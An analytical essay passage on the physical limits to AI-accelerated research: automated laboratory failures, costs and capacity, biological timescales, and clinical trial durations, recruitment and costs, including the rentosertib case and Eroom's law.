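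Software can recover from some faults without help, but in the system described in *La Agente Óptima* (2026), the same fault twice in a row stops the run until a person takes responsibility for the equipment. Software also can't yet make every correction a chemist would. *AI for Science in Space* (2026) notes that the A-Lab made two more of its target materials after people reground the samples and heated them to a higher temperature.

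Hidden failures do more damage. *AEGIS* (2026) warns that a robot can dispense the wrong amount of liquid without recording an error, and the AI then plans its next experiments from bad data. *Experiment-as-Code Labs* (2026) also warns of gradual changes in an instrument's calibration, which a person at the bench might notice. At the pace of the GPT-5 project, a dispenser that drifted for a week would spoil about 22 plates, or some 1,700 mixtures. The known samples on every plate would reveal a large error but might miss a small one.

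*Agentic AI for Self-Driving Laboratories in Soft Matter* (2026), a review of automated laboratories that study soft materials such as gels and polymers, finds that they fail more often because the software proposed a physically impossible experiment than because it chose a slightly worse one. Liquids clog the dispensers or set too early, and reagents change as they age. Better AI could avoid some of these experiments, but it would have to learn many of the physical limits from failures in the laboratory.

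### What longer hours add

A laboratory that works 40 hours a week can at most multiply its instrument time by

```
168 hours / 40 hours = 4.2
```

Liu and colleagues' water-testing station in China comes close to this limit. A trained operator completes 12 to 15 tests a day, each with 25 to 30 minutes of manual work. The robot arm moves no faster than a person but completes 40 to 45 a day because it works nearly all day and night. If it also worked weekends, it would finish 4.4 times as many tests a week as the operator. That is slightly more than 4.2 because the operator spends only about six hours of each working day on the tests.

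Many instruments would gain less. The electron microscope in the first section, for example, could gain at most 75 percent. Incubators already run at night, so they would gain little. Maintenance and breakdowns take some of the extra hours, and a robot that runs out of reagents at midnight sits idle until somebody refills it.

If a laboratory did get 4.2 times as much from all its physical inputs, the growth formula implies that a thousandfold increase in research labor would multiply its output by 14 instead of 3.3. This assumes the same elasticity and physical share as the previous section's example. But the laboratory would also have to buy 4.2 times as many reagents.

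Increasing capacity by more than a factor of 4.2 requires faster instruments, smaller samples or more machines. Smaller samples have been the cheapest option. A plate with 1,536 wells holds four times as many samples as one with 384, and the same robot can carry either. But a small sample may behave differently from a large one. GPT-5's cheapest mixture made about 3 grams of protein per liter in a small tube but only 0.3 grams per liter in a well, probably because the mixture in the well got less oxygen. The record of $422 a gram comes from the tubes, which people prepared by hand.

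### Costs and building times

Two laboratories at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in Washington State show how much building times differ. The smaller one, AMP2, studies microbes that live without oxygen. Ginkgo Bioworks announced the $4.66 million contract for it in July 2025, in *Accelerating Microbial Research for the Bioeconomy with the Environmental Molecular Sciences Laboratory* (2025). SCI's *Autonomous labs and AI to boost biotech research* (2025) gave January 2026, about six months later, as its start date. AMP2 has 18 instruments, according to SynBioBeta, and occupies 1,800 square feet of an existing building. Outside scientists cannot use it until 2027, the Tri-Cities Area Journal of Business reported.

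The larger one, M2PC, needs a new building. According to EMSL's *Microbial Molecular Phenotyping Capability (M2PC)*, the government approved it in fiscal 2024, construction began in October 2026 and it will open to users in fiscal 2029, about five years after approval. The tender on ConstructConnect capped the price of the building at $30 million.

| Laboratory | Cost | Size | Time to build |
|---|---|---|---|
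| AMP2, Washington State | $4.66 million | 18 instruments | about 6 months |
| M2PC, Washington State | up to $47 million, plus up to $30 million for the building | about 100 instruments | about 5 years |
| Microbe laboratory, Innovative Genomics Institute, California | $1 million | run by two people | not published |
| Water-testing station, China | about $10,000 for hardware | one robot arm | not published |

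AMP2 cost about $260,000 per instrument, and M2PC will cost about $480,000 per instrument, excluding the building. The instruments differ, but these prices don't suggest that larger automated laboratories cost less per instrument.

Ginkgo's own laboratory in Boston seems to have grown fastest. In late 2025, Ginkgo Bioworks' *Ginkgo provides an update on its third quarter financial results* said the laboratory would soon have 36 carts. By August 2026, Ginkgo Bioworks' *Ginkgo provides an update on its second quarter financial results* (2026) reported more than 100 robots there. If each cart has one robot, the number nearly tripled in about nine months. But the company spent only $4.6 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, far too little to buy dozens of instruments at AMP2's price. Much of the growth probably came from putting instruments it already owned onto carts.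 This adds robot-run capacity quickly, but other laboratories can do the same only if they have instruments to convert.

The University of Liverpool's Materials Innovation Factory cost £81 million, including its building. ARIA, a British government research funder, has so far tested its AI scientist on simulated instruments. In *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?*, Rowstron and Chadha (2026) asked several models to find the best mixture of 40 ingredients. When the models could write their own code, one used about 159 experiments on average and another about 35. The first found better mixtures, but it would have used more than four times as much capacity in a real laboratory.

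### Public programs

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) first planned to spend up to $100 million on a network of cloud laboratories. By August 2026, it had awarded $380 million over four years to 20 teams, and the Astera Institute, a charity, had added about $20 million. The teams cover biology, chemistry, metals and electronics. A team led by Virginia Tech will automate the making of experimental computer chips.

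The network's funding of $95 million a year is large for automated laboratories but small next to ordinary research spending. American universities spend $3.6 billion a year on equipment, so the network would add less than 3 percent to that even if all of its money bought instruments. Some of the money will go to staff and software instead.

The federal Genesis Mission, an AI-for-science program, backs automated laboratories with $5 billion, according to Ginkgo, which hopes to sell the equipment. Spread over five years, that would be $1 billion a year, more than a quarter of what universities now spend annually on equipment.

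### The cost of an experiment

Robots save most on routine tests that a laboratory repeats thousands of times. At 13 or 14 tests a day, a water-testing operator completes about 3,400 a year. At the American pay of $100,000 used earlier, each test costs about $30 in labor. If the $10,000 Chinese station lasts two years, works 300 days a year and takes up a quarter of an engineer's time, each test costs about 40 cents in hardware and $2 in the engineer's pay. With a full-time engineer, the total would rise to about $8.

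Cloud laboratories sell experiments by the sample. Ginkgo Bioworks' *Ginkgo Cloud Lab* lists prices from $39 for making a protein without cells and measuring the yield to $199 for making it in bacteria and purifying it. If a scientist costs $50 an hour, needs four hours to run a batch of the $39 tests by hand, and already has the instruments, the cloud laboratory is cheaper only for batches of five samples or fewer. Results from the cloud take 6 to 11 days.

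Almost none of the $39 pays for ingredients, since the contents of one well cost about 3 cents by Smith and colleagues' figures. At the previous record's cost per liter, the mixtures on all 580 plates would have cost about $7,500. If the eight people who loaded the machines spent only a tenth of their time on the project for six months, their pay came to about $40,000. Smith and colleagues write that reagents and consumables, rather than personnel, make up most of the cost of experiments in an automated laboratory. That may be true once a procedure is running smoothly, but it probably wasn't for this project.

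### Tasks that resist robots

Robots are best at moving thin liquids between standard plates. Coley, who builds automated chemistry systems at MIT, says that handling sticky powders, thick liquids and unstable chemicals still requires more dexterous and reliable machines. He describes today's best systems as fast and reliable only within a well-defined set of experiments, and he doubts that those experiments will yield the new molecules people most need.

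For *Beyond the Desk*, Hou, Cheng and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 scientists about physical work. Neuroscientists implant sensors in rodents' brains, and a mistake can waste months. Fusion researchers handle fuel capsules partly by feel. A primate researcher follows chimpanzees through forests in the Republic of Congo. The scientists mostly wanted AI to track tasks and organize notes, and didn't think it could match their skills. The interviews show what these scientists trust AI to do, which may lag behind what robots can do. But the tasks they describe are hard to automate because each animal, capsule or field site is a little different and failures have serious consequences.

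Chemistry with liquids and cell biology in plates should therefore gain capacity first. Animal research and fieldwork will take longer, as will building new instruments, which often requires parts that nobody has made before.

### Tenfold growth

Automated laboratories could probably grow tenfold within a few years because there are so few of them. If they have 1,000 instruments, growing tenfold would take 9,000 more. At $500,000 each, these would cost $4.5 billion, not much more than American universities spend on equipment in a year. The crew that installed AMP2's 18 instruments in six months could install 36 a year, so about 80 such crews could install all 9,000 in three years.

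Multiplying all laboratory capacity by ten is far harder. The instruments in use at American universities cost about $27 billion:

```
same hours as now:       9 × $27 billion = $243 billion
around the clock:        (10 / 4.2 − 1) × $27 billion = $37 billion
```

The first sum equals 68 years of purchases at the present rate, and the second equals about ten. Neither includes the cost of buildings or robots, and the second assumes that every instrument now runs only 40 hours a week. Much of what universities buy also replaces worn-out equipment, and instruments that run four times as long will wear out sooner. Equipment can therefore grow along with AI labor only if instrument makers expand enormously, even if laboratories run around the clock.

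Reagents and other supplies could also run short. In 2020 and 2021, demand for Covid tests left laboratories short of pipette tips for months, and automated laboratories use tips and plates in large numbers. Specialized ingredients can also be hard to get. GPT-5 suggested several enzymes that might have lowered the cost of protein further, but the researchers couldn't buy most of them.

Skilled people may be scarcer than parts. Someone has to turn each new procedure into instrument instructions, test it and find out why it fails. AI agents can increasingly write the instructions, but testing takes machine time and often requires a person in the room.

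The instruments come from established makers such as Agilent, Tecan and Thermo Fisher, but Ginkgo supplies the carts and software for both Washington State laboratories and for three of the NSF teams. Ginkgo lost $57 million on its continuing business in the second quarter of 2026 and had $302 million in cash and securities at the end of June. It expects to use $125 million to $150 million in 2026. At that rate its money would last a little over two years, so it may need new sales or investors before M2PC opens.

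## Biological time and clinical trial capacity

Automated laboratories can run more experiments at once, but an experiment on living things still lasts as long as cells take to grow, animals to age or patients to get better or worse. The delays are longest in medicine, where a drug has to go through years of trials before doctors can prescribe it. Biology accounts for only part of that time, and much of the rest goes to finding volunteers, getting permission and raising money.

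### How long living things take

| Process | Typical time |
|---|---|
| A common gut bacterium divides | 20 minutes |
| A human cell in a dish divides | about a day |
| A newborn mouse grows up and has pups | 9 to 12 weeks |
| A laboratory mouse dies of old age | 2 to 3 years |
| Median survival after a diagnosis of idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a scarring of the lungs | 2 to 4 years |
| Median follow-up in one trial for early prostate cancer | 9 years |

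The figure for lung scarring comes from Proffitt (2026), in *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*. The prostate cancer trial is an example from Budish, Roin and Williams (2015), in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?*.

More thinking doesn't speed up any of these processes, though more laboratory capacity can sometimes shorten the wait. A laboratory can grow a billion cells from a single cell in 30 rounds of division, which takes about a month. If it starts with a thousand cells, 20 rounds are enough. But a scientist who has edited a gene often has to start from one cell so that every descendant carries the same edit.

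Mouse breeding has a firmer minimum time. To get mice that lack two genes, a scientist can cross a strain that lacks one with a strain that lacks the other, then cross the offspring. On average, one pup in 16 in the second generation will lack both genes. A litter of seven has a 36 percent chance of including such a pup, and ten litters have a 99 percent chance. With extra cages, she can raise more litters at once and avoid repeating the second cross, but she can't skip a generation, and the pups she wants won't be adults until about five months after the first cross. Gene editing removed much of this delay, because a scientist can now disable both genes in the same fertilized egg.

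Researchers who study aging can save time by starting treatment in middle-aged mice or by using worms that live for about three weeks. However, longer life in worms is weak evidence that a treatment would extend life in people.

Steps that depend on earlier results can sometimes run in parallel, at a price. A project might need three one-month experiments in a row, where each result determines which of five versions of the next experiment to run. Done in order, the project takes three experiments and three months. A laboratory that ran every possible version at once would finish in one month, but it would need

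```
1 + 5 + 25 = 31 experiments
```

Tripling the speed takes ten times the materials and 31 times the bench space. AI agents could help by listing the possible versions and discarding unlikely ones. The speedup isn't possible when a later step needs the living product of an earlier one, as in the mouse crosses.

### From laboratory tests to approval

New drugs normally go through three phases of trials in people. Phase I mainly tests safety, Phase II looks for the first evidence that the drug works, and Phase III tests it in larger groups. *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US* (Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues, 2024) estimated the averages below from trial contracts, government records and published studies, mostly for 2000 to 2018.

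| Stage | Months until the next stage starts | People per trial | Cost per person | Drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory and animal tests | 31 | – | – | 68% |
| Phase I | 17 | 51 | $81,000 | 60% |
| Phase II | 27 | 235 | $59,000 | 36% |
| Phase III | 26 | 630 | $53,000 | 66% |
| Review by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | 16 | – | – | 88% |

These times add up to 9.8 years, of which 7.2 come after the first volunteer takes the drug. An approved drug costs an average of $172.7 million to develop, and Phase III accounts for more than half of that. Including the cost of failed drugs raises the figure to $515.8 million per approval. Including the 11 percent a year that investors could have earned elsewhere while they waited raises it to $879.3 million. That lost return is about two-fifths of the total, so a company that finishes sooner also saves a great deal of money.

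IQVIA's *Accelerating Drug Development from First in Human to Approval* (2026) reports a higher median time for clinical development, 10 years in 2025, and attributes it to slow enrollment, longer trials and longer gaps between trials. The gaps grew by three months, according to the IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026). During a gap, a company analyzes results, plans the next trial and looks for money, so AI could probably shorten it.

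Success rates have also fallen. Sertkaya and colleagues estimate that about one drug in eight that enters Phase I reaches the market. Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?* gives one in 15 for 2014 to 2023. Phase II has the lowest success rate in both sets of figures, at 28 percent in Norstella's.

### Making everything else instant

Amdahl's law gives the most that faster thinking could do for a single drug. If a program takes ten years, seven of them clinical, and AI makes all the other work instant, then

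```
speedup = 10 / 7 = 1.43
```

The answer is 1.36 with Sertkaya and colleagues' times. It falls to 1.26 if clinical development takes IQVIA's figure of 10 years and laboratory tests still take 2.6 years.

This limits how soon one drug can arrive but not how many arrive each year. A company could finish ten drugs in the same seven years by running ten programs in parallel, as Amodei expects for biology in general, but it would need about ten times as many volunteers.

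### Rentosertib

Insilico Medicine used its AI platform to pick the protein that its IPF drug, rentosertib, acts on and to design the molecule. According to Proffitt, the company identified the protein at the end of 2019, and its chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, says its fastest programs take 9 to 18 months to produce a drug candidate, after which "you're moving with the speed of traffic".

The first volunteers took rentosertib about two years after Insilico Medicine identified its target protein. A Phase IIa trial then enrolled 71 patients at 22 sites in China, according to MedPath's *AI-Discovered Drug Rentosertib Shows Promising Phase IIa Results for Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis*. Insilico's *Insilico Initiates Phase III* (2026) reports that patients on 60 milligrams once a day could breathe out 98.4 milliliters more air after 12 weeks. The trial had four groups of about 18 patients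 each, which is very few for a disease that progresses at different speeds in different people.

Insilico then skipped Phase IIb, the larger trial companies often use to choose a dose, according to Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF*. This may save a year or more, but if the dose is wrong, the company will find out in its most expensive trial. The first Phase III patient took the drug on September 9, 2026, the company reported that month in *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3...* Proffitt describes the rest of the plan as follows.

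| Step | Months |
|---|---|
| Enroll 320 patients at about 50 sites | 26 |
| Treat the last patient for 52 weeks | 12 |
| Produce first results | 1 |
| Prepare the application | 3 |
| Wait for approval | 6 |

If everything goes well, approval will come in September 2030, nearly 11 years after the company identified the protein. Even if discovery had been instant, the whole program would have been only about 1.2 times as fast.

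Only 12 of the 48 months in the table depend on how the disease develops. Enrollment takes more than twice as long, because the plan assumes that each site will find about one patient every four months. At the same rate, 200 sites would enroll everyone in six and a half months, and results would come almost 20 months sooner.

### Patients, sites and investigators

The rate of one patient every four months is not unusually slow. *Control, Fludrocortisone or Midodrine for the treatment of Orthostatic Hypotension (CONFORM-OH)*, a British trial of drugs for low blood pressure on standing, recruited at the same rate, enrolling 13 patients at nine sites that were open for a combined 52 months. Staff screened 282 people, of whom 49 were eligible. Before that, 41 sites had shown interest, but 20 never returned a questionnaire, and getting sponsorship and ethical permission took nine months. The researchers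 closed the trial after its pilot stage.

Many clinical trials stop early because too few patients join. *Trends and Predictors of Premature Termination of Cardiovascular Trials* covers 2,202 heart and circulation trials that stopped early. Low recruitment was the stated reason for 43 percent, while 8 percent stopped because the treatment looked unlikely to work. *Exploring scalable assessment methods for terminated trials in ClinicalTrials.gov* reports that 48 percent of 367 terminated trials at German and Californian university hospitals stopped because of low recruitment.

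Sertkaya and colleagues' averages allow a rough count of the volunteers behind each new drug. A successful drug goes through two trials in Phase I, two in Phase II and three in Phase III, with about 2,500 people in all. For each approval, however, eight drugs enter Phase I, 4.8 enter Phase II and 1.7 enter Phase III:

```
Phase I:    8.0 × 102 people   =   816
Phase II:   4.8 × 470 people   = 2,264
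Phase III:  1.7 × 1,890 people = 3,268
total                          = 6,348
```

The multiplications use unrounded numbers of drugs. The total is probably too high, because companies often abandon a failing drug before running every trial in a phase.

The IQVIA Institute counted 79 new drugs launched worldwide in 2025. At about 6,300 volunteers each, they would have needed half a million people. Ten times as many drugs would need five million, a tiny fraction of the world's population. Volunteers are scarce only for particular diseases and near particular hospitals. If a rare disease has 5,000 known patients, one average Phase III trial would need an eighth of them. Tomašev and colleagues add that trials need enough patients from minority groups, and that some people distrust researchers or live far from a trial site.

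Trial sites need doctors to act as investigators, along with nurses, a pharmacy and time for extra appointments. A single site that found one patient every four months would need more than 1,800 years to recruit the roughly 5,500 Phase II and III patients enrolled per approved drug. AI can search medical records for eligible patients and do much of the paperwork, which would let the same investigators run more trials.

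### Fewer failures

Since most drugs fail, better candidates would let the same volunteers yield more approvals. The gain depends heavily on which failures AI prevents.

| Change | Volunteers per approved drug |
|---|---|
| None | 6,300 |
| Phase I success rises from 60% to 75% | 6,200 |
| Phase II success doubles from 36% to 72% | 4,800 |
| No drug fails in Phase III | 4,200 |
| No drug fails at all | 2,500 |

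Even perfect choices would yield only about 2.5 times as many drugs from the same number of volunteers.

So far AI has helped mostly in Phase I, where avoiding a failed trial saves the fewest volunteers. Roland (2026), in *Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal on AI-Enabled Programs*, reports that 75 percent of small companies' AI-enabled drugs passed Phase I over the latest three years, well above the rate for comparable drugs without AI. In Phase II they did no better than the others, and too few have finished Phase III to compare. The sample is small, and most of the drugs act on proteins that researchers already knew to be promising. One likely explanation is that AI is good at designing safe molecules with good drug properties but not yet at predicting whether acting on a protein will help patients.

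Better drugs can also make trials smaller. The number of patients a trial needs falls with the square of the drug's effect, so testing a drug that works twice as well takes about a quarter as many patients. Testing a drug as effective as insulin was for diabetes would take very few. If AI found such drugs, the saving could far exceed the 2.5-fold limit, which assumes that trials stay the same size.

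### Eroom's law

The long rise in the cost of new drugs suggests that making drug candidates cheaper to find and test does not necessarily make new drugs cheaper to develop. Between 1950 and 2010, the number of drugs approved per billion dollars of research, after inflation, fell roughly a hundredfold, or by half about every nine years, according to the OECD's *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*. This happened even though DNA sequencing, automated drug screening and computational chemistry either appeared or became far cheaper over the same period, which let companies test many more candidates for the same money.

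The OECD essay gives two linked causes. New drugs have to beat old ones that become cheap when their patents expire, which pushes companies toward diseases that have resisted treatment, such as advanced Alzheimer's. For those diseases, laboratory animals and cell cultures poorly predict what will work in people, so testing more candidates helps little.

If a laboratory test's scores for drug candidates have a correlation of 0.5 with the drugs' real value in patients, the highest-scoring of 10,000 candidates is, on average, 1.9 standard deviations better than a typical candidate. If the correlation is 0.8, the highest-scoring of only 100 candidates is 2.0 standard deviations better, so improving the test helps slightly more than testing 100 times as many candidates.

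Economists and industry analysts disagree on whether Eroom's law still holds. According to the OECD essay, annual approvals roughly doubled after 2010, but each new drug now treats fewer patients, partly because companies have turned to rare diseases. Deloitte's *Sixteen Years of Watching the Needle Move* reports that large companies' average cost per drug rose from $1.19 billion in 2010 to $2.67 billion in 2025. At that rate, the cost doubles every 13 years, or about every 25 years in real terms if the figures are not adjusted for inflation. *The pharmaceutical productivity gap* (2024) puts the cost above $3.5 billion and concludes that a lasting recovery "remains elusive". The rise has probably slowed considerably since 2010, but none of these sources shows costs falling.

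The estimates differ from Sertkaya and colleagues' $879 million partly because that study calculated the cost of a drug from the price of each trial, while Deloitte looked at what large companies spend on research.

### Trials that companies avoid

Companies can also choose which diseases to work on, and they tend to avoid slow ones. Budish and colleagues compare two prostate cancer trials published in 2011. The trial for cancer that had spread followed patients for a median of 12.8 months and took three years in total, and a company paid for it. The trial for early cancer followed patients for a median of 9.1 years and took 18 years in total, and the US government paid for it.

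The difference comes from how long patients live. About 20 percent of men with the advanced cancer survive five years, compared with 80 percent of men with the early cancer. At constant death rates, it would take about two years for half the advanced group to die and more than 15 years for half the early group.

Enrolling more patients can replace some of that waiting. If a trial needs 300 deaths to give a clear answer, it will take about eight years with 1,000 patients who have the early cancer, and under two years with 4,000. The extra 3,000 patients would cost around $280 million, based on Sertkaya and colleagues' figure of about $93,000 per patient for a cancer drug in Phase III. This works only if the drug's benefit shows up early, because a pill that prevents cancer 15 years later needs a 15-year trial however many people take part.

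Budish and colleagues found the same pattern in cancer trials from 1973 to 2011. Nearly 12,000 trials were for cancers that had spread, about 6,000 were for localized cancers and only 523 were for prevention. Drug companies avoided long trials more than public funders did.

One possible reason is that patents last 20 years from filing, and companies usually file before trials begin. A three-year trial leaves up to 17 years of exclusive sales, and an 18-year trial leaves two, though US law can restore up to five years. Another is that managers and investors may be impatient. Budish and colleagues couldn't tell which reason matters more. If patents are the main cause, governments could start the patent term when a drug goes on sale. Subsidies for long trials would help in either case.

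Budish and colleagues estimate that the delays took 890,000 years of life, worth about $89 billion, from American patients diagnosed with cancer in 2003 alone. Trials for slow cancers are long because of biology, but the missing trials result from law and finance, and they would still not be run if drug candidates were discovered faster.

### Surrogate endpoints

A *surrogate endpoint* is an early measurement that regulators accept in place of the outcome that matters to patients, such as tumor shrinkage instead of survival. Budish and colleagues found no tendency for companies to avoid slower-progressing cancers among those where the FDA allows surrogates. All six drugs approved to prevent cancer at the time of their study had relied on surrogates or on publicly funded trials.

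*Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* finds that clinical development is about three years shorter for drugs with accelerated approval, which lets a company sell a drug in the United States based on a surrogate endpoint while it gathers more evidence. Some of that difference may reflect which drugs qualify, since regulators reserve the program for serious diseases.

A surrogate can mislead. Doctors once gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because these often come before sudden death. In 1989, the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial showed that the drugs suppressed the irregular heartbeats, but that more than twice as many patients died on the drugs as on a placebo. Only a trial that counted deaths could have revealed this. A surrogate therefore saves time on later drugs, after long trials of earlier ones have shown that it can be trusted.

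### Sharing volunteers

Platform trials need fewer volunteers because they test several treatments against one shared control group. If ten drugs each need 300 treated patients and 300 controls, separate trials would enroll 6,000 people and a platform trial would enroll 3,300.

British researchers started the best-known platform trial, RECOVERY, in March 2020 to test Covid treatments. It enrolled its first patient about nine days after they drafted the plan. By mid-June some 175 hospitals had enrolled more than 11,500 patients, and the trial had shown that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, cut deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third. Hospitals enrolled an average of about 23 patients a month each, roughly 90 times the rate assumed for each site in rentosertib's plan.

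RECOVERY had several advantages that a trial for lung scarring lacks. Wards were full of eligible patients, and the main result was whether a patient was alive after 28 days. Companies with rival drugs may also refuse to share a trial that could show which drug is better. But other trials could copy RECOVERY's quick permissions, very short forms for doctors and use of ordinary hospitals.

### Infecting volunteers on purpose

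In an ordinary vaccine trial, researchers wait for people to catch the disease. If 1 percent of unvaccinated people catch it in six months, researchers need 6,000 unvaccinated volunteers to see 60 cases. In a *human challenge trial*, researchers deliberately infect volunteers. If half of the unvaccinated volunteers get sick, 120 are enough to see 60 cases, and the wait may be a week or two. The FDA approved a cholera vaccine in 2016 largely on evidence from this kind of trial.

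Challenge trials suit infections that doctors can cure or that are mild in healthy young adults, but young adults may respond differently from the older people who most need protection. The trials also take time to prepare. British researchers first infected volunteers with Covid in March 2021, about three months after Britain had begun vaccinating the public. Challenge trials cannot be used for cancer or lung scarring, because nobody can safely cause these conditions on purpose.

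### Simulated control patients

Trials can also use fewer volunteers if a model, trained on past patients, predicts how each new patient would have done without the drug. *Revolutionizing Clinical Trials* (2025), a manifesto written partly by people at drug companies, argues for these "digital twins". It says Phase III trials often cost more than $500 million and cites Sertkaya and colleagues, but their figure of that size covers the whole development of a drug, including failures. Their estimate for all of a drug's Phase III trials is $89 million.

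Simulated patients can replace a control group or make it more informative. Replacing the group is riskier, because the model that simulates them learned from patients who had different doctors and perhaps better or worse care. Without a real control group, any error in the model's predictions looks like an effect of the drug.

Researchers can avoid this by still assigning patients to drug or placebo at random and using the predictions only to adjust for some of the variation between patients. If predictions and outcomes have a correlation of 0.5, the trial needs 25 percent fewer patients. The saving would reach half only if the correlation rose to 0.7. At a correlation of 0.5, a trial of rentosertib's size would need 240 patients instead of 320 and finish enrollment about six months sooner. The European Medicines Agency accepted a method of this kind in 2022.

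### Regulators and other countries

If the FDA's 16-month review took no time, the average drug's development would speed up by a factor of only 1.16. Regulators have more influence through what they require earlier in development. *Clinical development and marketing application review times for novel orphan-designated drugs* covers drugs for rare diseases approved between mid-2020 and mid-2023. Those in the FDA's fast-track or breakthrough programs took a median of 7.2 years to develop, compared with 8.2 years for the rest. The comparison includes only 72 drugs, and promising drugs are more likely to get into the programs.

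Companies can also recruit in more countries. Insilico ran its Phase IIa trial in China because the country has many IPF patients and trials there enroll quickly, Zhavoronkov said in GEN's *Insilico Plans Pivotal Trial for AI-Based IPF Candidate*. But a regulator elsewhere may not accept the result. In 2022 the FDA declined to approve sintilimab, a lung cancer drug whose main trial had enrolled patients only in China. A company that must repeat a trial for a second regulator loses much of the time it saved and uses another set of volunteers.

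### Where biology sets the pace

Depending on the drug, biology sets anywhere from a small part to most of the timetable. Rentosertib's two later trials treat patients for 12 and 52 weeks, about 15 months in total. If the drug reaches the market on schedule, it will have spent almost nine years in trials and review. Safety checks and dose-finding need some of the remaining time, but much of it goes to enrollment, planning and paperwork, which money, better rules and AI could shorten.

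In the early prostate cancer trial, by contrast, the median patient's follow-up took up half of the 18 years. Trials average 1.1 years for eye and ear drugs and 3.9 years for cancer and immune-system drugs, according to *Pipeline progress and portfolio management of the top 30 pharma companies*. Faster recruitment should shorten trials by the largest proportion where patients respond within weeks.

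Aging is the hardest case, because a trial that waited to see whether healthy people lived longer would take decades. Zhavoronkov hopes that rentosertib will eventually slow aging as well as treat lung scarring. His company looks for drug targets using "aging clocks", which estimate a person's biological age from proteins, gene activity and chemical marks on DNA. It will also collect protein data from the Phase III patients.

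An aging clock could become a surrogate endpoint. Researchers can check whether a clock predicts death without waiting years for results, because hospitals stored blood samples decades ago, and AI could do most of the analysis. This would not show whether a drug that turns back the clock also lengthens life, so the first drug tested that way would still need the long trial.
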